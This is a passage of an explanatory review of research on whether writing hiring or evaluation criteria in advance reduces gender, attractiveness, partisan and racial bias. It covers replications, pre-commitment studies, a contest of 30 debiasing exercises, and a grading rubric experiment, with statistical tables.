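The argument in *Constructed Criteria* has two steps. Men who learned about the applicant first favoured the man, and men who committed to criteria first did not. Tierney and colleagues tested only the first step, since all of their participants read about the applicant before rating the criteria. They didn't find the bias that commitment is meant to prevent, and they didn't test commitment, so their results can't show that it fails.

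But doubt about the bias also weakens the second step, because the improvement was measured against the same men who showed the bias, a group of only about 30 who hadn't committed to criteria. If their 1.53-point preference for the male applicant was a fluke, commitment had no bias to remove, and most of the apparent improvement was just the difference between an unusual group of men and an ordinary one.

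The exact gap between the two sets of results is uncertain because it depends on how much ratings varied in 2005. If their standard deviation was about 2 points, which is a guess, the man's lead was about 0.77 standard deviations, more than twice what the forecasters expected and far outside the range that fits the 2020 data.

Tierney and colleagues probably couldn't have settled the matter by adding a commitment condition. They found no bias against women for commitment to reduce, so the most it could have done was remove the men's slight preference for Karen. To have an 80% chance of detecting the complete removal of that gap of 0.13 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 7,700 men, more than eight times as many as took part.

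In such an experiment, commitment would also count as a success if it lowered the woman's rating relative to the man's, which isn't what most universities intend when they recommend fixing the criteria early. Prior commitment, if it works, restrains favouritism towards either men or women. An institution that adopts it to hire more women could be disappointed, particularly if its evaluators already favour women.

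The participants in 2020 rated the importance of the criteria after reading about the applicant but before giving a hiring verdict. Having just stated what the job required, they may have felt some pressure to give a verdict consistent with their ratings. This is a much weaker restraint than committing in advance, because they could still choose criteria to suit Brian. On average they didn't, and the order of the questions alone seems unlikely to have removed a large bias, but an experiment that asked for the verdict first would rule this out.

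The failure to replicate concerns only the police chief studies. The earlier experiments by Norton and colleagues and by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner are still reasons to think that people shift criteria, but they can't replace the lost evidence that committing to criteria first reduces bias.

### Why the bias might have gone missing

The simplest explanation is that the original results were false positives. The samples were small, and the key test of commitment only just reached significance. According to Tierney and colleagues, none of the original effects they targeted replicated, and several went in the opposite direction. Both the 2005 and 2007 papers reported bias against women, so chance would have to explain more than one result. This is more plausible than it may seem, because researchers who hadn't registered their analyses could try several and report the ones that gave significant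 results.

Society may also have changed. Tierney and colleagues note that the original experiments took place more than 15 years earlier, that stereotypes about women's competence have since changed, and that the #MeToo movement may have made people more alert to the mistreatment of women. In their data, participants who rejected sexist beliefs tended to favour Karen. If this explanation is right, the 2005 results could have been correct for their time, and committing to criteria could have reduced bias then even if the same exercise now produces little bias to reduce.

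The blog post *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring* lists several experiments on academic hiring that also found a preference for women. In a Nordic survey experiment with a sample of 775, women's CVs were rated higher than men's for competence and hireability. In another study, staff at one American university were over 10 percentage points more likely to favour a woman than an equally qualified man. The post argues for one side and its list isn't a systematic review, but these results make it harder to dismiss the 2020 findings as a quirk of an online panel.

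However, social change doesn't easily explain who favoured whom. Tierney and colleagues point out that men support #MeToo and feminism less than women do, yet the men leaned towards Karen. If changing convictions were the cause, women should have leaned towards her at least as strongly.

This is one reason Tierney and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that participants guessed the purpose of the study and tried not to look sexist. Men are more likely than women to say that they fear appearing sexist. Participants who had taken part in a similar study were also more likely to favour the woman. Tierney and colleagues acknowledged in their plan that a panel recruited by a survey firm contains many people who regularly answer questionnaires, and warned that an online sample would favour this explanation.

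The materials may have made the study's purpose easier to guess. A participant who unscrambles sentences about Barbie and make-up, and then reads about a woman who wants to run a police department, could easily suspect a connection.

Some of the evidence fits this account poorly. The tasks beforehand affected men's ratings, which shouldn't have happened if men were only managing appearances. Men favoured Karen more after the statements about objectivity, and rated her less favourably after writing about a failure than after writing about a success. Men who wrote about a failure treated the two applicants about equally. Tierney and colleagues suggest that men overcorrect for fear of looking sexist, until something threatens their self-image and they try to protect that instead. They call this idea highly speculative, which seems right because the pattern was picked out from a large number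 of tests.

The exclusions removed participants who said that the applicant's gender had influenced them, which should have included at least some of the men who were knowingly generous to Karen. The men's lean towards her did not shrink. But people trying to look fair may not admit to this influence in a questionnaire, and 508 men are too few to measure a small change.

These explanations can all be partly true. A false positive in 2005 would explain why the bias against women was absent in 2020, but a preference for women, if real, would need another cause. Since the men's result is compatible with zero, a chance finding in 2005 is enough to explain most of the results, and the case for a more elaborate explanation is fairly weak.

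If participants guess the study's purpose, there is more reason to suspect that the men who committed to criteria first in 2005 were trying not to look sexist. Those men slightly favoured the woman, much as the men did in 2020. If they were trying not to look sexist, committees that already expect scrutiny for sexism would gain little from committing early.

### Where a bias remains to be removed

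The missing bias in the police chief exercise doesn't mean that evaluators have become fair in general. The employers in Barron and colleagues' experiment still favoured men, although they could presumably guess as easily as anyone else that the researchers were interested in gender.

Together, the two experiments are discouraging for prior commitment, because they found little of the discrimination it addresses, in which people shift their criteria to favour men. Tierney and colleagues gave people an opportunity to do this, and on average they didn't take it. Barron and colleagues found a clear bias towards men, but most of it didn't depend on shifting criteria. Neither experiment involved a real committee, where members have to justify their choices to colleagues and may have more use for shifting criteria as an excuse.

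Studies that look only at gender may also miss bias. In *Gender and Race stereotypes and post doc candidates* (2023), evaluators across departments found women more likeable than men, but those in physics rated Black women, and Latino candidates of both sexes, as the least hireable for a postdoctoral post. An experiment that asked half of such evaluators to weight the criteria before reading the CVs would at least have a gap to reduce. It would still have to find out whether the gap came from the weights or from the scores, since commitment directly restrains only the weights.

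Tierney and colleagues' paper does include a test of prior commitment, but participants in that test judged scientific studies about child care instead of judging job applicants.

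## Judging a study's method before knowing its result

People can shift their criteria when they judge research, just as they can when they judge applicants. A reader who dislikes a study's conclusion may decide its method was weak, but would have accepted the same method if they had liked the conclusion. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed this with people who held strong views on the death penalty. Participants read about studies with different methods and conclusions, and their opinion of each study's quality depended on its conclusion.

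*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) tested whether prior commitment prevents this. The experiment is the last of six in a psychology doctoral dissertation. Outside hiring, it is the closest test of the idea behind the 2005 commitment experiment.

### Choosing the better method first

The participants were parents who had already chosen home care or day care, and people who expected to face that choice. They read about research comparing how the two affect children. One method was random assignment, in which researchers decide by chance which children go to day care. The other was statistical matching, in which researchers compare children in day care with similar children at home.

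Random assignment deals better with hidden differences between families, but families who let a researcher choose their child care may be unusual. A reader who wants to dismiss either kind of study can therefore find a reasonable argument for doing so. Similarly, an employer can find a reasonable argument for favoring either education or experience.

Ebersole asked some participants which method they considered more valid before they learned what the studies had found. The others made no such commitment. As Tierney and colleagues describe the results, uncommitted participants rejected the method and findings of a study that contradicted their beliefs about child care. For participants who had committed, initial beliefs did not predict how they evaluated the evidence, and they changed their beliefs more after reading it.

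Ebersole registered the prediction about commitment in advance and tested it on a large sample, so this result is better supported than the one from the beach and the town fair. The change in participants' beliefs is more informative than their ratings of the method. People who rate a method before knowing the result can't let the result influence their rating, whether or not that rating restrains them later. But participants could update their beliefs only after learning the findings, when they could still have found another reason to dismiss them.

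The first five studies in the dissertation suggest another way commitment might work. Participants did a difficult anagram task and reported a prediction of their performance either before or after it. Those who reported beforehand gave predictions further from their actual performance, and changed their view of their own verbal ability more. Committing to a prediction made their error harder to miss, without restricting what they could conclude. Written hiring criteria might help in the same way, but only if panel members later compare their choice with the list and notice a mismatch.

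### Expectations as well as wishes

People may reject a study because they want a different answer or because they expect one. They usually want the answer they expect, so the two reasons are hard to tell apart. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, looked for people whose hopes and beliefs conflicted. They recruited 36 people who expected to have children and believed that home care was better than day care. Half of them planned to use day care anyway, so they had a reason to hope they were wrong.

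All participants read about two fictional studies with opposite results, one using random assignment and the other using matching. The researchers varied which study favoured day care. The table shows how highly participants rated the matching study relative to the random-assignment study, on a standardised scale.

| Participants' plan | Matching study favoured day care | Matching study favoured home care |
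|---|---|---|
| Home care | −0.43 | 0.02 |
| Day care | 0.55 | −0.14 |

Both groups preferred whichever method supported their plans, although the preference was only marginally significant among those planning home care. Those planning to use day care also changed their minds about the facts. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 means home care is far superior, their average fell from 7.72 to 4.89, while the other group's fell only from 7.89 to 7.17. But each average in the table comes from about nine people. The difference between the two groups' patterns is 1.14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.2.

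Tierney and colleagues, whose team included both Ebersole and Uhlmann, checked this finding in Ebersole's much larger dataset and found the reverse. When participants' wishes and beliefs conflicted, their evaluations followed their beliefs, so wishes had no influence for commitment to reduce. Parents who had already made their choice were no more biased than people who were still planning, though they should have had more to rationalise. Tierney and colleagues registered this analysis after Ebersole had collected the data, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than Ebersole's own registered prediction.

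This widens the case for prior commitment. Uhlmann and Cohen thought commitment worked by denying an excuse to people who wanted to favour the male applicant. If it also limits the effect of expectations, it could help when an evaluator doesn't want to favour men but expects a man to suit the job and, without noticing, gives most weight to whatever he is good at. It wouldn't stop an evaluator from acting on an expectation directly, without changing any criteria, as some employers in Barron and colleagues' experiment may have done.

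Some researchers doubt that judging evidence by prior beliefs is a bias. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, a review of why people disagree about climate change, argues that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning is consistent with people wanting to be accurate but differing on which sources are credible. Suppose, for example, that a reader is 80% sure that home care is better than day care and thinks that half of all child-care studies are sound. Sound studies get the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones 50% of the time. By the rules of probability, even a reader who doesn't want either answer should put the chance that a study is sound at about 60% if it favours home care, but only 34% if it favours day care.

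This argument justifies suspecting that something went wrong in a particular study, but it is a poor reason to change one's mind about whether random assignment is generally better than matching, the kind of standard Ebersole asked people to state. Likewise, an evaluator who learns that an applicant is a woman learns nothing about whether police chiefs need a good education.

### Rating a study with its result hidden

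Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, used a related design to study political bias. Celniker had co-written an earlier analysis, *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018), which pooled 51 experiments and found that people evaluated information more favourably when it suited their politics. The average correlation was 0.245, with almost no difference between liberals and conservatives. Critics replied that many of these experiments couldn't distinguish bias from reasonable use of prior beliefs.

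Celniker compared people who rated a study's method before they knew the result with people who rated it afterwards. Participants in the four experiments, 4,010 in all, answered specific questions, such as whether the sample was too small, whose answers shouldn't depend on whether the result is welcome.

In one of the four, participants read about a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states, one with the death penalty and one without. They rated, among other things, whether ten pairs were enough and how well the murder rate measures violent crime. About half of the 466 people in the analysis answered before seeing the result, and the rest answered after learning that the death-penalty state had the lower murder rate in eight of the ten pairs.

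Among people who knew the result, ratings of the study's quality were 0.26 points higher for each extra point of support for the death penalty. That amounts to a difference of about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale between the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters. Among those who didn't know the result, the difference was −0.02 per point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Supporters and opponents therefore had much the same standards for this kind of research until they learned which side it helped. Across the experiments, the bias came mostly from people marking down unwelcome studies, and less from people praising welcome ones.

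These experiments also complicate the claim that beliefs bias people's ratings but wishes don't. Celniker and Ditto (2024), who published them as *Of preferences and priors*, reported that preferences and prior beliefs had independent biasing effects on the ratings. The two are hard to separate, since support for the death penalty correlated at 0.72 with believing that it deters crime. People may also have stronger wishes about politics than about child-care research. Expectations appear to be enough to produce the bias, but wishes may also contribute.

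Hiding the result did not make people judge each aspect of a study separately. Those who approved of the sample size tended to approve of everything else, and the answers were equally correlated in both groups. By a rough calculation, the average correlation between any two answers was about 0.5. Some of this may just reflect how much people trust research in general. But when a hiring panel scores several criteria separately, its general impression of the applicant will probably influence every score.

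### Hiding the result and stating a standard

Celniker cites both blind auditions and the police chief experiments to explain how irrelevant information biases judgement. Hiding information prevents it from influencing a judgement while it stays hidden, but a stated standard has to work after the evaluator has seen the information and has a reason to abandon the standard.

| Experiment | What people stated in advance | What they didn't yet know |
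|---|---|---|
| Police chief, 2005 | How important each quality is | The applicant's gender |
| Ebersole, Study 6 | Which research method is more valid | What the studies found |
| Celniker | How good one study's method is | What that study found |

The first two are commitments to something like a weight, while Celniker's participants gave scores. Their scores were fair because, as in blind hiring, they lacked the information that would have biased them, and they had no promise to keep.

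Celniker did find that, after everyone had seen the result, people who had rated the method blind differed from the others in how credible they found unwelcome findings and in how they updated their beliefs. This suggests that an earlier judgement can restrain a later one, perhaps because it is awkward to call a sample inadequate after calling it adequate. But this is evidence about committing to a score for a particular study, and a hiring panel can't score an application before opening it.

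An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of stating a standard in advance from the effect of hiding the result. Half of the participants would say which method is better before reading anything, and half would not. Within each half, some would then rate a study with its result visible and others with it hidden. If people who stated a standard and saw the result rated the study as fairly as people who rated it blind, stating the standard would be enough by itself.

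Some scientific journals both hide a study's results from reviewers and commit in advance to a publication decision. In a registered report, reviewers assess the method before there are any results, and the journal publishes a sound study whatever the results. A hiring panel that fixes its criteria but then gives an overall rating is much less tightly bound by its commitment.

### From studies to applicants

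The problem Ebersole studied resembles hiring in the ways that matter most to the theory. Evaluators have an expectation and can choose between two defensible standards, and their choice determines whether the evidence supports what they expected. The child-care result makes it more plausible that committing to criteria in advance could work in hiring, even though the original evidence from hiring is so weak.

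Hiding an applicant's identity is harder than hiding a study's result, so a remedy that works without hiding anything would be more valuable in hiring than in judging studies. But the experiments on research provide little evidence that committing to criteria reduces bias when evaluators can still see the result.

A ranking also constrains judgement less when applicants have scores on several criteria. If two studies disagree and differ only in method, deciding which method is better settles which study to trust. But suppose a panel has declared experience more important than education. Applicant C scores 8 for experience and 4 for education, and applicant D scores 5 and 9. With weights of 0.7 for experience and 0.3 for education, C wins by 6.8 to 6.2. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, D wins by 6.8 to 6.2. Both sets of weights are consistent with the declaration, so a panel member can still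 choose a favourite by deciding afterwards how much more important experience is. Only setting numerical weights in advance would prevent this, and every further criterion adds room for adjustment.

Panels also have better reasons than readers of research to revise their standards. Readers can learn almost nothing from a study's result about whether its type of method is valid, but a panel can learn something about the job or the labour market from the applications. If all 60 applicants have the required degree, education no longer helps to choose between them, and the panel may sensibly look for something else. Holding the panel to its original criteria would prevent useful changes as well as biased ones. Panels also have to apply the same standard to the sixtieth file as to the first, a task that people who judge one or two studies don't face.

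Ebersole's design suggests a better way to test commitment in hiring. It relates each person's evaluations to their initial beliefs, so it can detect bias even if opposite biases cancel out in the average. The police chief experiments mainly compared average ratings of men and women, and by 2020 evaluators showed no average preference for the man that commitment could reduce. In a new experiment, researchers could ask evaluators some days beforehand whether they expect men or women to make better police chiefs, then test whether committing to criteria weakens the link between that expectation and their ratings.

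## Self-written and supplied criteria in a contest of 30 interventions

Participants in the police chief experiments judged a single applicant. Roy and colleagues had each participant judge 64 applicants, which is closer to a committee's work, and studied a bias that appears reliably, the preference for attractive people. They ran the study as a contest. Teams of researchers from around the world submitted 30 short exercises meant to make people judge more fairly, and 90% of the teams had at least one member who had published on stereotypes, prejudice or discrimination. Roy and colleagues tested the exercises on more than 20,000 people in four rounds.

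Eight of the exercises dealt with criteria. In five, participants made up their own criteria or decision rule, and in the other three the researchers supplied them. An exercise had to take less than seven minutes and leave the judging task unchanged. Roy and colleagues also ruled out any mention of attractiveness because they wanted methods that could work against other biases too.

### The judging task

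The contest used the Judgment Bias Task, which Axt, Nguyen and Nosek (2018) introduced in *The Judgment Bias Task*. Participants select members for an imaginary academic honour society. Each application shows grade averages in science and humanities (each out of 4), an interview score out of 100, a rating of the recommendation letters from poor to excellent, and a photograph, which should not affect the decision.

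Each applicant's total is the sum of the four qualifications, with the interview score divided by 25 and the letters counted from 1 for poor to 4 for excellent, so that all four are on the same scale. An applicant with 3.5 in science, 3.7 in humanities, good letters and an interview score of 70 has 3.5 + 3.7 + 3 + 2.8 = 13 points. Half of the applicants have 13 points and half have 14, so every decision has a right answer, but participants don't know the formula.

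Participants first preview all 64 applications for one second each, to get an idea of the range. They then accept or reject each one, aiming to accept about half. All the exercises in the contest came before these decisions, but some parts of them came after the preview.

### Sensitivity and acceptance threshold

Two measures from signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made under uncertainty, separate noise from bias. Let H be the share of 14-point applicants that a participant accepts, and F the share of 13-point applicants. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher shares become positive and lower shares negative. The formulas are:

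sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

acceptance threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is high, meaning there is little noise, when someone accepts many of the better applicants and few of the worse ones. The acceptance threshold is low when someone accepts many of both the better and worse applicants. Bias is the threshold for less attractive applicants minus the threshold for attractive ones.

The acceptance rates of 204 students in the first experiment by Axt, Nguyen and Nosek serve as an example:

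| | Attractive applicants | Less attractive applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Better applicants accepted (H) | 76.3% | 69.9% |
| Worse applicants accepted (F) | 36.6% | 28.0% |
| z(H) | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| z(F) | −0.34 | −0.58 |
| Sensitivity | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Acceptance threshold | −0.19 | 0.03 |

The students distinguished better from worse applicants about equally well in both groups, but their threshold for accepting attractive applicants was 0.22 lower. (The published difference is 0.24 because Axt and colleagues calculated it for each student and then averaged.) Of the 32 applicants in each group, the students accepted about 18 of the attractive ones and fewer than 16 of the others.

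Noise and bias can change separately. In *Reducing Discrimination*, Axt and Lai (2019) gave some participants only 1.8 seconds per decision. These participants decided correctly 61% of the time, compared with 67% for people without a time limit, but the threshold difference was 0.17 in both groups. In another experiment, warning people about favouring attractive applicants reduced the threshold difference from 0.11 to 0.01 and hardly affected accuracy.

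Axt and Lai also tried removing the photographs. People who saw only the qualifications were right 69.7% of the time, compared with 67.5% for people who also saw the faces. Most mistakes in this task therefore happen because people find it hard to combine four scores, not because of looks.

### What participants wrote or received

In the self-written exercise called Criteria from Mean Values, participants watched for the range of scores during the preview and then estimated the average for each qualification. They read an example rule that required above-average scores on at least three qualifications, then wrote their own by completing the sentence "I will only accept candidates if…" They saw their rule again just before they began deciding.

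Criteria from Min-Max Values comes closest to the advice that search committees receive. Participants read that people are less biased when they outline their criteria before selecting anyone. They received the range of scores for each qualification and decided what an applicant would need. They typed their criteria and also wrote them on paper to keep in view.

Participants in Minimal Threshold Criteria did a practice round, read about the benefits of committing in advance, and set a minimum for each of the four qualifications. They were supposed to accept only applicants who exceeded all four minimums. In the Single-Criterion Exercise, participants practised on applications without photographs, chose the qualification they considered most relevant, and wrote a rule using only that one. This was meant to stop them from weighting the qualifications differently for different applicants.

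The fifth exercise, the Personal Information Avoidance Rule, fits poorly with the others. Participants saw a list that separated the photograph from the qualifications and indicated which information they should focus on to judge without bias, but they didn't set any standard for the qualifications.

The supplied rules were more specific. Under the Two-Out-of-Three Rule, participants accepted an applicant who met at least two of three conditions: a science average above 3.3, excellent letters, and an interview score above 80. They practised on three applications, with feedback. In the Criteria Reinforcement Exercise, participants received the applicants' average for each qualification and accepted those who were above average overall. They first practised on eight applications, with feedback.

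The third supplied rule, in an exercise called Propositional-Statistical Learning, was more complicated. Participants accepted applicants with a science average above 3.5 and an interview score above 75. They also accepted applicants who were "reasonably close" to both cutoffs and had a humanities average above 3.5. They practised on 16 applications.

Participants made each decision themselves and could ignore the rule, so none of this was strictly scoring by rule. If they had followed any exact rule based only on the qualifications, the threshold difference would have averaged zero, because each application was equally likely to be paired with an attractive face. Even a poor rule removes this bias if people follow it, but accuracy also depends on how good the rule is.

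### Which effects survived a second test

Study 1 used 11,196 volunteers, and Study 2 retested the 11 most promising or uncertain exercises on 4,446 paid participants. The table shows accuracy and the threshold difference for both studies.

| Exercise | Accuracy, Study 1 | Accuracy, Study 2 | Threshold difference, Study 1 | Threshold difference, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exercise (control) | 66.5% | 67.8% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
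| *Self-written* | | | | |
| Criteria from Mean Values | 65.7% | 67.4% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Criteria from Min-Max Values | 67.3% | 66.7% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Single-Criterion Exercise | 66.2% | 65.0% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Minimal Threshold Criteria | 65.4% | Not tested | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Personal Information Avoidance Rule | 66.2% | Not tested | 0.09 | Not tested |
| *Supplied* | | | | |
| Two-Out-of-Three Rule | 79.5% | 80.3% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
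| Criteria Reinforcement Exercise | 74.6% | 73.7% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Propositional-Statistical Learning | 65.3% | 64.5% | 0.04 | 0.004 |

In Study 1, six of the 30 exercises significantly reduced the threshold difference, and all six were among the eight that dealt with criteria. Testing 30 exercises on two measures should produce about three false positives, and the p-values for the self-written exercises were only between .01 and .05. But five of the six, all except Min-Max Values, reduced the difference again in Study 2, which is good evidence that getting people to think about criteria can reduce this bias.

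Seven of the other 22 exercises made people aware of bias, and none of the seven worked. In one, participants read about orchestras that put musicians behind a screen at auditions, and were invited to cover each photograph with a hand. Covering the photographs would have removed the bias, but participants were as biased as the control group. More than 80% of people in the control groups believed they hadn't used attractiveness, so many participants may have seen no need to cover the faces.

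Mean Values reduced bias by making people stricter, especially with attractive applicants. In Study 2, the threshold for attractive applicants was 0.15 higher than in the control group, and the threshold for the others was 0.08 higher. The Criteria Reinforcement Exercise made people much stricter with everyone. They accepted only 39% of applicants, although the instructions were to accept about half.

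These differences are small when counted in places. By a rough calculation from the Study 2 averages, the control group accepted about 1.3 more of the 32 attractive applicants than of the 32 less attractive ones. That gap falls to about 0.5 with Mean Values and 0.2 with the Two-Out-of-Three Rule. That rule's higher sensitivity alone would have reduced the gap only to about 1.0, so most of the improvement came from less bias rather than less noise.

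### Why the supplied rules were more accurate

Two of the supplied rules greatly improved accuracy, but none of the self-written ones did. People using the Two-Out-of-Three Rule were about ten percentage points more accurate than people in Axt and Lai's experiment who never saw a photograph. They must have learned how to combine the qualifications, as well as paying less attention to faces.

The information was unusually good because the teams had access to all the application profiles. Roy and colleagues describe the effective rules as reverse-engineered from the difference between the better and worse applicants. A real hiring committee can't know which applicants are better before it writes its rubric.

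Practice with feedback probably explains only a little of the gain. In another exercise, Trial-and-Error Feedback, participants judged 32 practice applications and learned after each one whether they were right, but received no ready-made rule. Their accuracy in Study 2 was 69.2%, 1.4 percentage points above the control group.

Participants' own rules were often no better than their unaided judgement. One person in the Mean Values group required one grade average above 3.5, the other above 3.1, letters rated at least good, and an interview score above 77. Roy and colleagues calculated that following this rule exactly would have given 67.2% accuracy, about the same as having no rule. A participant in the Single-Criterion Exercise decided to reject everyone with a science average below 3.3, which would have given 54.6%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Requiring an interview score of at least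 75 would have given 71.9%, so even a single criterion could have helped if people had known which to choose.

Supplied rules can also fail. The rule in Propositional-Statistical Learning would have produced 70.3% accuracy under one reasonable reading of "reasonably close", but participants reached only about 65%. They may have found the rule too complicated or interpreted its vague part badly. In Study 2, this group had almost no bias but made more mistakes than people with no rule. Roy and colleagues dropped this exercise and the Single-Criterion Exercise from later rounds because misjudging more applicants is a poor way to make treatment of the two groups more equal.

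The supplied criteria were better informed than the self-written ones and came with feedback, so the contest doesn't show that they worked better because someone else wrote them. A fairer comparison would give each participant's self-written criteria to a stranger and test whether the participant or the stranger judged with less bias. If they did equally well, it wouldn't matter who had written the criteria.

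### Before or after seeing the applicants

In Mean Values, the most successful self-written exercise, participants wrote their rules after the preview had shown them every application and every face for a second, so they weren't committing to criteria in advance.

Participants in Min-Max Values received the score ranges before the preview and outlined their criteria before starting the task. This is the clearest case of prior commitment among the self-written exercises, but its effect did not hold in Study 2. Roy and colleagues let each team decide which parts of its exercise came before or after the preview, and they do not clearly describe the order for the other self-written exercises.

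These results don't show that writing criteria after a first look works better, because the two exercises differed in other ways, such as whether participants estimated typical scores themselves or received a range. Roy and colleagues suggest that estimating the averages may have taught people to look at the scores and not the faces. The difference in results may also be partly chance. Min-Max Values left more bias than Mean Values in Study 2 (p is about .02 by a rough calculation), but they did equally well in Study 1, and combining the two studies gives a p-value of about .08.

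The preview probably gave participants little chance to tailor a rule to a favourite, because in one second they could notice a face but hardly take in four scores. Faces were also paired with applications at random, so no general rule would reliably favour attractive people. Participants could still shift criteria from case to case, by excusing a weak interview in one attractive applicant and weak grades in another. A written rule may have restrained that, even if they wrote it after the preview.

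Mean Values therefore supports committing to criteria before making decisions, which is a weaker requirement than committing before seeing any applicants. A committee that skims its applications before writing criteria has a much better chance of remembering a favourite's strengths, so the result gives no reason to think that this order is safe.

Another pair of experiments on the same task came closer to testing prior commitment. Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022), in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, asked some participants to write down, before the task, which criteria they would use and why those criteria mattered. Their threshold difference was 0.08 instead of 0.13 in the first experiment and 0.11 instead of 0.16 in the second. Neither reduction was statistically significant, and accuracy hardly changed.

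Both reductions are about a third of the bias, and pooling them gives a p-value of about .07. Writing criteria in advance may therefore have a small benefit that even experiments with several hundred people per group can miss. But people who read about the exercises expected much more. They ranked this one the most likely of six to work, and 61% to 80% of them, depending on the sample, thought it would reduce discrimination.

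Only two exercises worked in those experiments. Making an "if-then" plan to ignore faces reduced bias, and waiting four seconds before each decision reduced noise. Axt, Yang and Deshpande point out that only the plan named the source of the bias. Axt and Lai describe an earlier experiment in which committing to be objective reduced bias as long as people also learned that applicants would differ in attractiveness. Although this was a commitment to objectivity rather than to criteria, it suggests that committees might gain more from writing criteria if they also knew which bias to look out for. The contest couldn't test this because its rules barred any mention of attractiveness.

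### Political affiliation and hiring experience

Four exercises went on to Studies 3 and 4: the Two-Out-of-Three Rule, the Criteria Reinforcement Exercise, Criteria from Mean Values and Trial-and-Error Feedback. Study 3 tested 2,006 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each application now had a party logo as well as a photograph, and people favoured applicants from their own party far more than they favoured attractive ones.

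Study 4 again tested attractiveness alone, with 2,162 people who said they had hiring experience. Most had more than a year of it, but without an exercise, participants were about as biased as the volunteers in Study 1. The table shows the threshold differences, with those for Study 3 calculated from the published averages.

| Exercise | Own party favoured, Study 3 | Attractive applicants favoured, Study 3 | Attractive applicants favoured, Study 4 |
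|---|---|---|---|
| No exercise (control) | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Two-Out-of-Three Rule | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Criteria Reinforcement Exercise | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Criteria from Mean Values | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trial-and-Error Feedback | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The two supplied rules removed most of both biases in Study 3, although participants received no warning about party loyalty. Self-written rules halved the political bias but had no detectable effect on the attractiveness bias, which was small to begin with. Practice with feedback reduced neither bias. In Study 4 all four exercises reduced the bias, but the reduction from feedback was significant only in a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. The two-tailed p-value was .058.

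Roy and colleagues pooled Studies 1, 2 and 4, which all measured only attractiveness bias. The two supplied rules, the Two-Out-of-Three Rule and Criteria Reinforcement, each reduced bias by 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for Mean Values and 0.10 for feedback. The effects on sensitivity were 1.35 for the Two-Out-of-Three Rule, 1.04 for Criteria Reinforcement, 0.19 for feedback and 0.02 for Mean Values. People who wrote their own rules in Mean Values therefore got about two-thirds of the reduction in bias but almost none of the improvement in accuracy. Mean Values was the best of the five self-written exercises, so a committee that writes its own criteria may not do as well.

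### How far the results apply to real selection

Nobody checked whether participants followed their instructions. When a self-written exercise failed, participants may have ignored the rule they wrote, or the rule may have left too much to their discretion. Comparing each person's decisions with their rule would help to distinguish these explanations, at least where the rule was exact.

Some participants may also have quit before finishing. In Study 1, the four groups that had to write a real rule had 295 to 325 people each at the end, compared with 400 in the control group. Roy and colleagues excluded anyone who accepted fewer than 20% of applicants, which a person with a strict rule might easily do. Including these people changed only 3 of 99 results across the four studies, but that check couldn't cover participants who quit. If the less patient ones quit, those who stayed may have been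 unusually careful. But they were no more accurate than the control group, which makes this less of a worry.

All four studies used the same task, with imaginary applicants and decisions that affected nobody. The applicants in the photographs were all white, of college age and smiling. Participants could accept half of them, whereas an employer may have one job for a hundred people. Roy and colleagues note that scarcity may make bias worse. Participants started judging within minutes of the exercise, but a search committee may read applications over several weeks. The contest provides no evidence on how long the effects last.

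Few selection decisions have a known right answer against which to measure accuracy. Committees may disagree about whether experience matters more than education, and they cannot settle that with a formula. The large gains in accuracy from the supplied rules are therefore unlikely to carry over unless a committee has good evidence about what predicts success. The reduction in bias could carry over more easily, because it depends on people following a rule, whether or not the rule is right.

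The task was also unusually favourable to written criteria because the applications came already scored. In a real interview, the person assessing an applicant often sees their face and assigns the scores, so a bias towards attractive applicants can affect the scores themselves.

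## Teachers grading the same essay with and without a rubric

Teachers marking a story have to produce the scores themselves, unlike participants in the contest. The best-known evidence that a rubric can reduce bias in scoring comes from an experiment by the education researcher David Quinn. Quinn (2021) describes it in *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, a magazine article based on a 2020 journal paper.

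### One story, two scales

A survey firm recruited 1,549 American teachers, 69% of them white, who taught preschool through high school. Each read a story about a weekend, in a child's handwriting, supposedly by a boy in second grade (age seven or eight). According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, the story was 22 words long and had misspellings such as "FRIND". The boy's brother was called Dashawn in one version, to suggest a Black author, and Connor in the other, to suggest a white one. Each teacher saw one version, chosen at random.

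Teachers first rated the story on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level. Quinn didn't tell them what to look for. On the next screen they rated the same story with a four-level rubric. From lowest to highest, the levels were for a story that didn't manage to recount an event, one that only attempted to, one that "recounts an event with some detail", and one that gave a full, well-developed account.

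Teachers could not go back and change the first rating. Every teacher therefore used both scales, always in the same order.

The table shows the percentage of teachers who rated the story "at grade level" or higher on the first scale, and the percentage who rated it "with some detail" or higher on the rubric.

| Teachers | Scale | Black author | White author | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
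| All | Grade level | 30.6% | 35.3% | 4.7 |
| All | Rubric | 36.4% | 37.0% | 0.6 |
| White | Grade level | 30.1% | 38.1% | 8.0 |
| White | Rubric | 36.5% | 37.1% | 0.6 |
| Women | Grade level | 32.1% | 39.4% | 7.3 |
| Women | Rubric | 33.1% | 36.1% | 3.0 |

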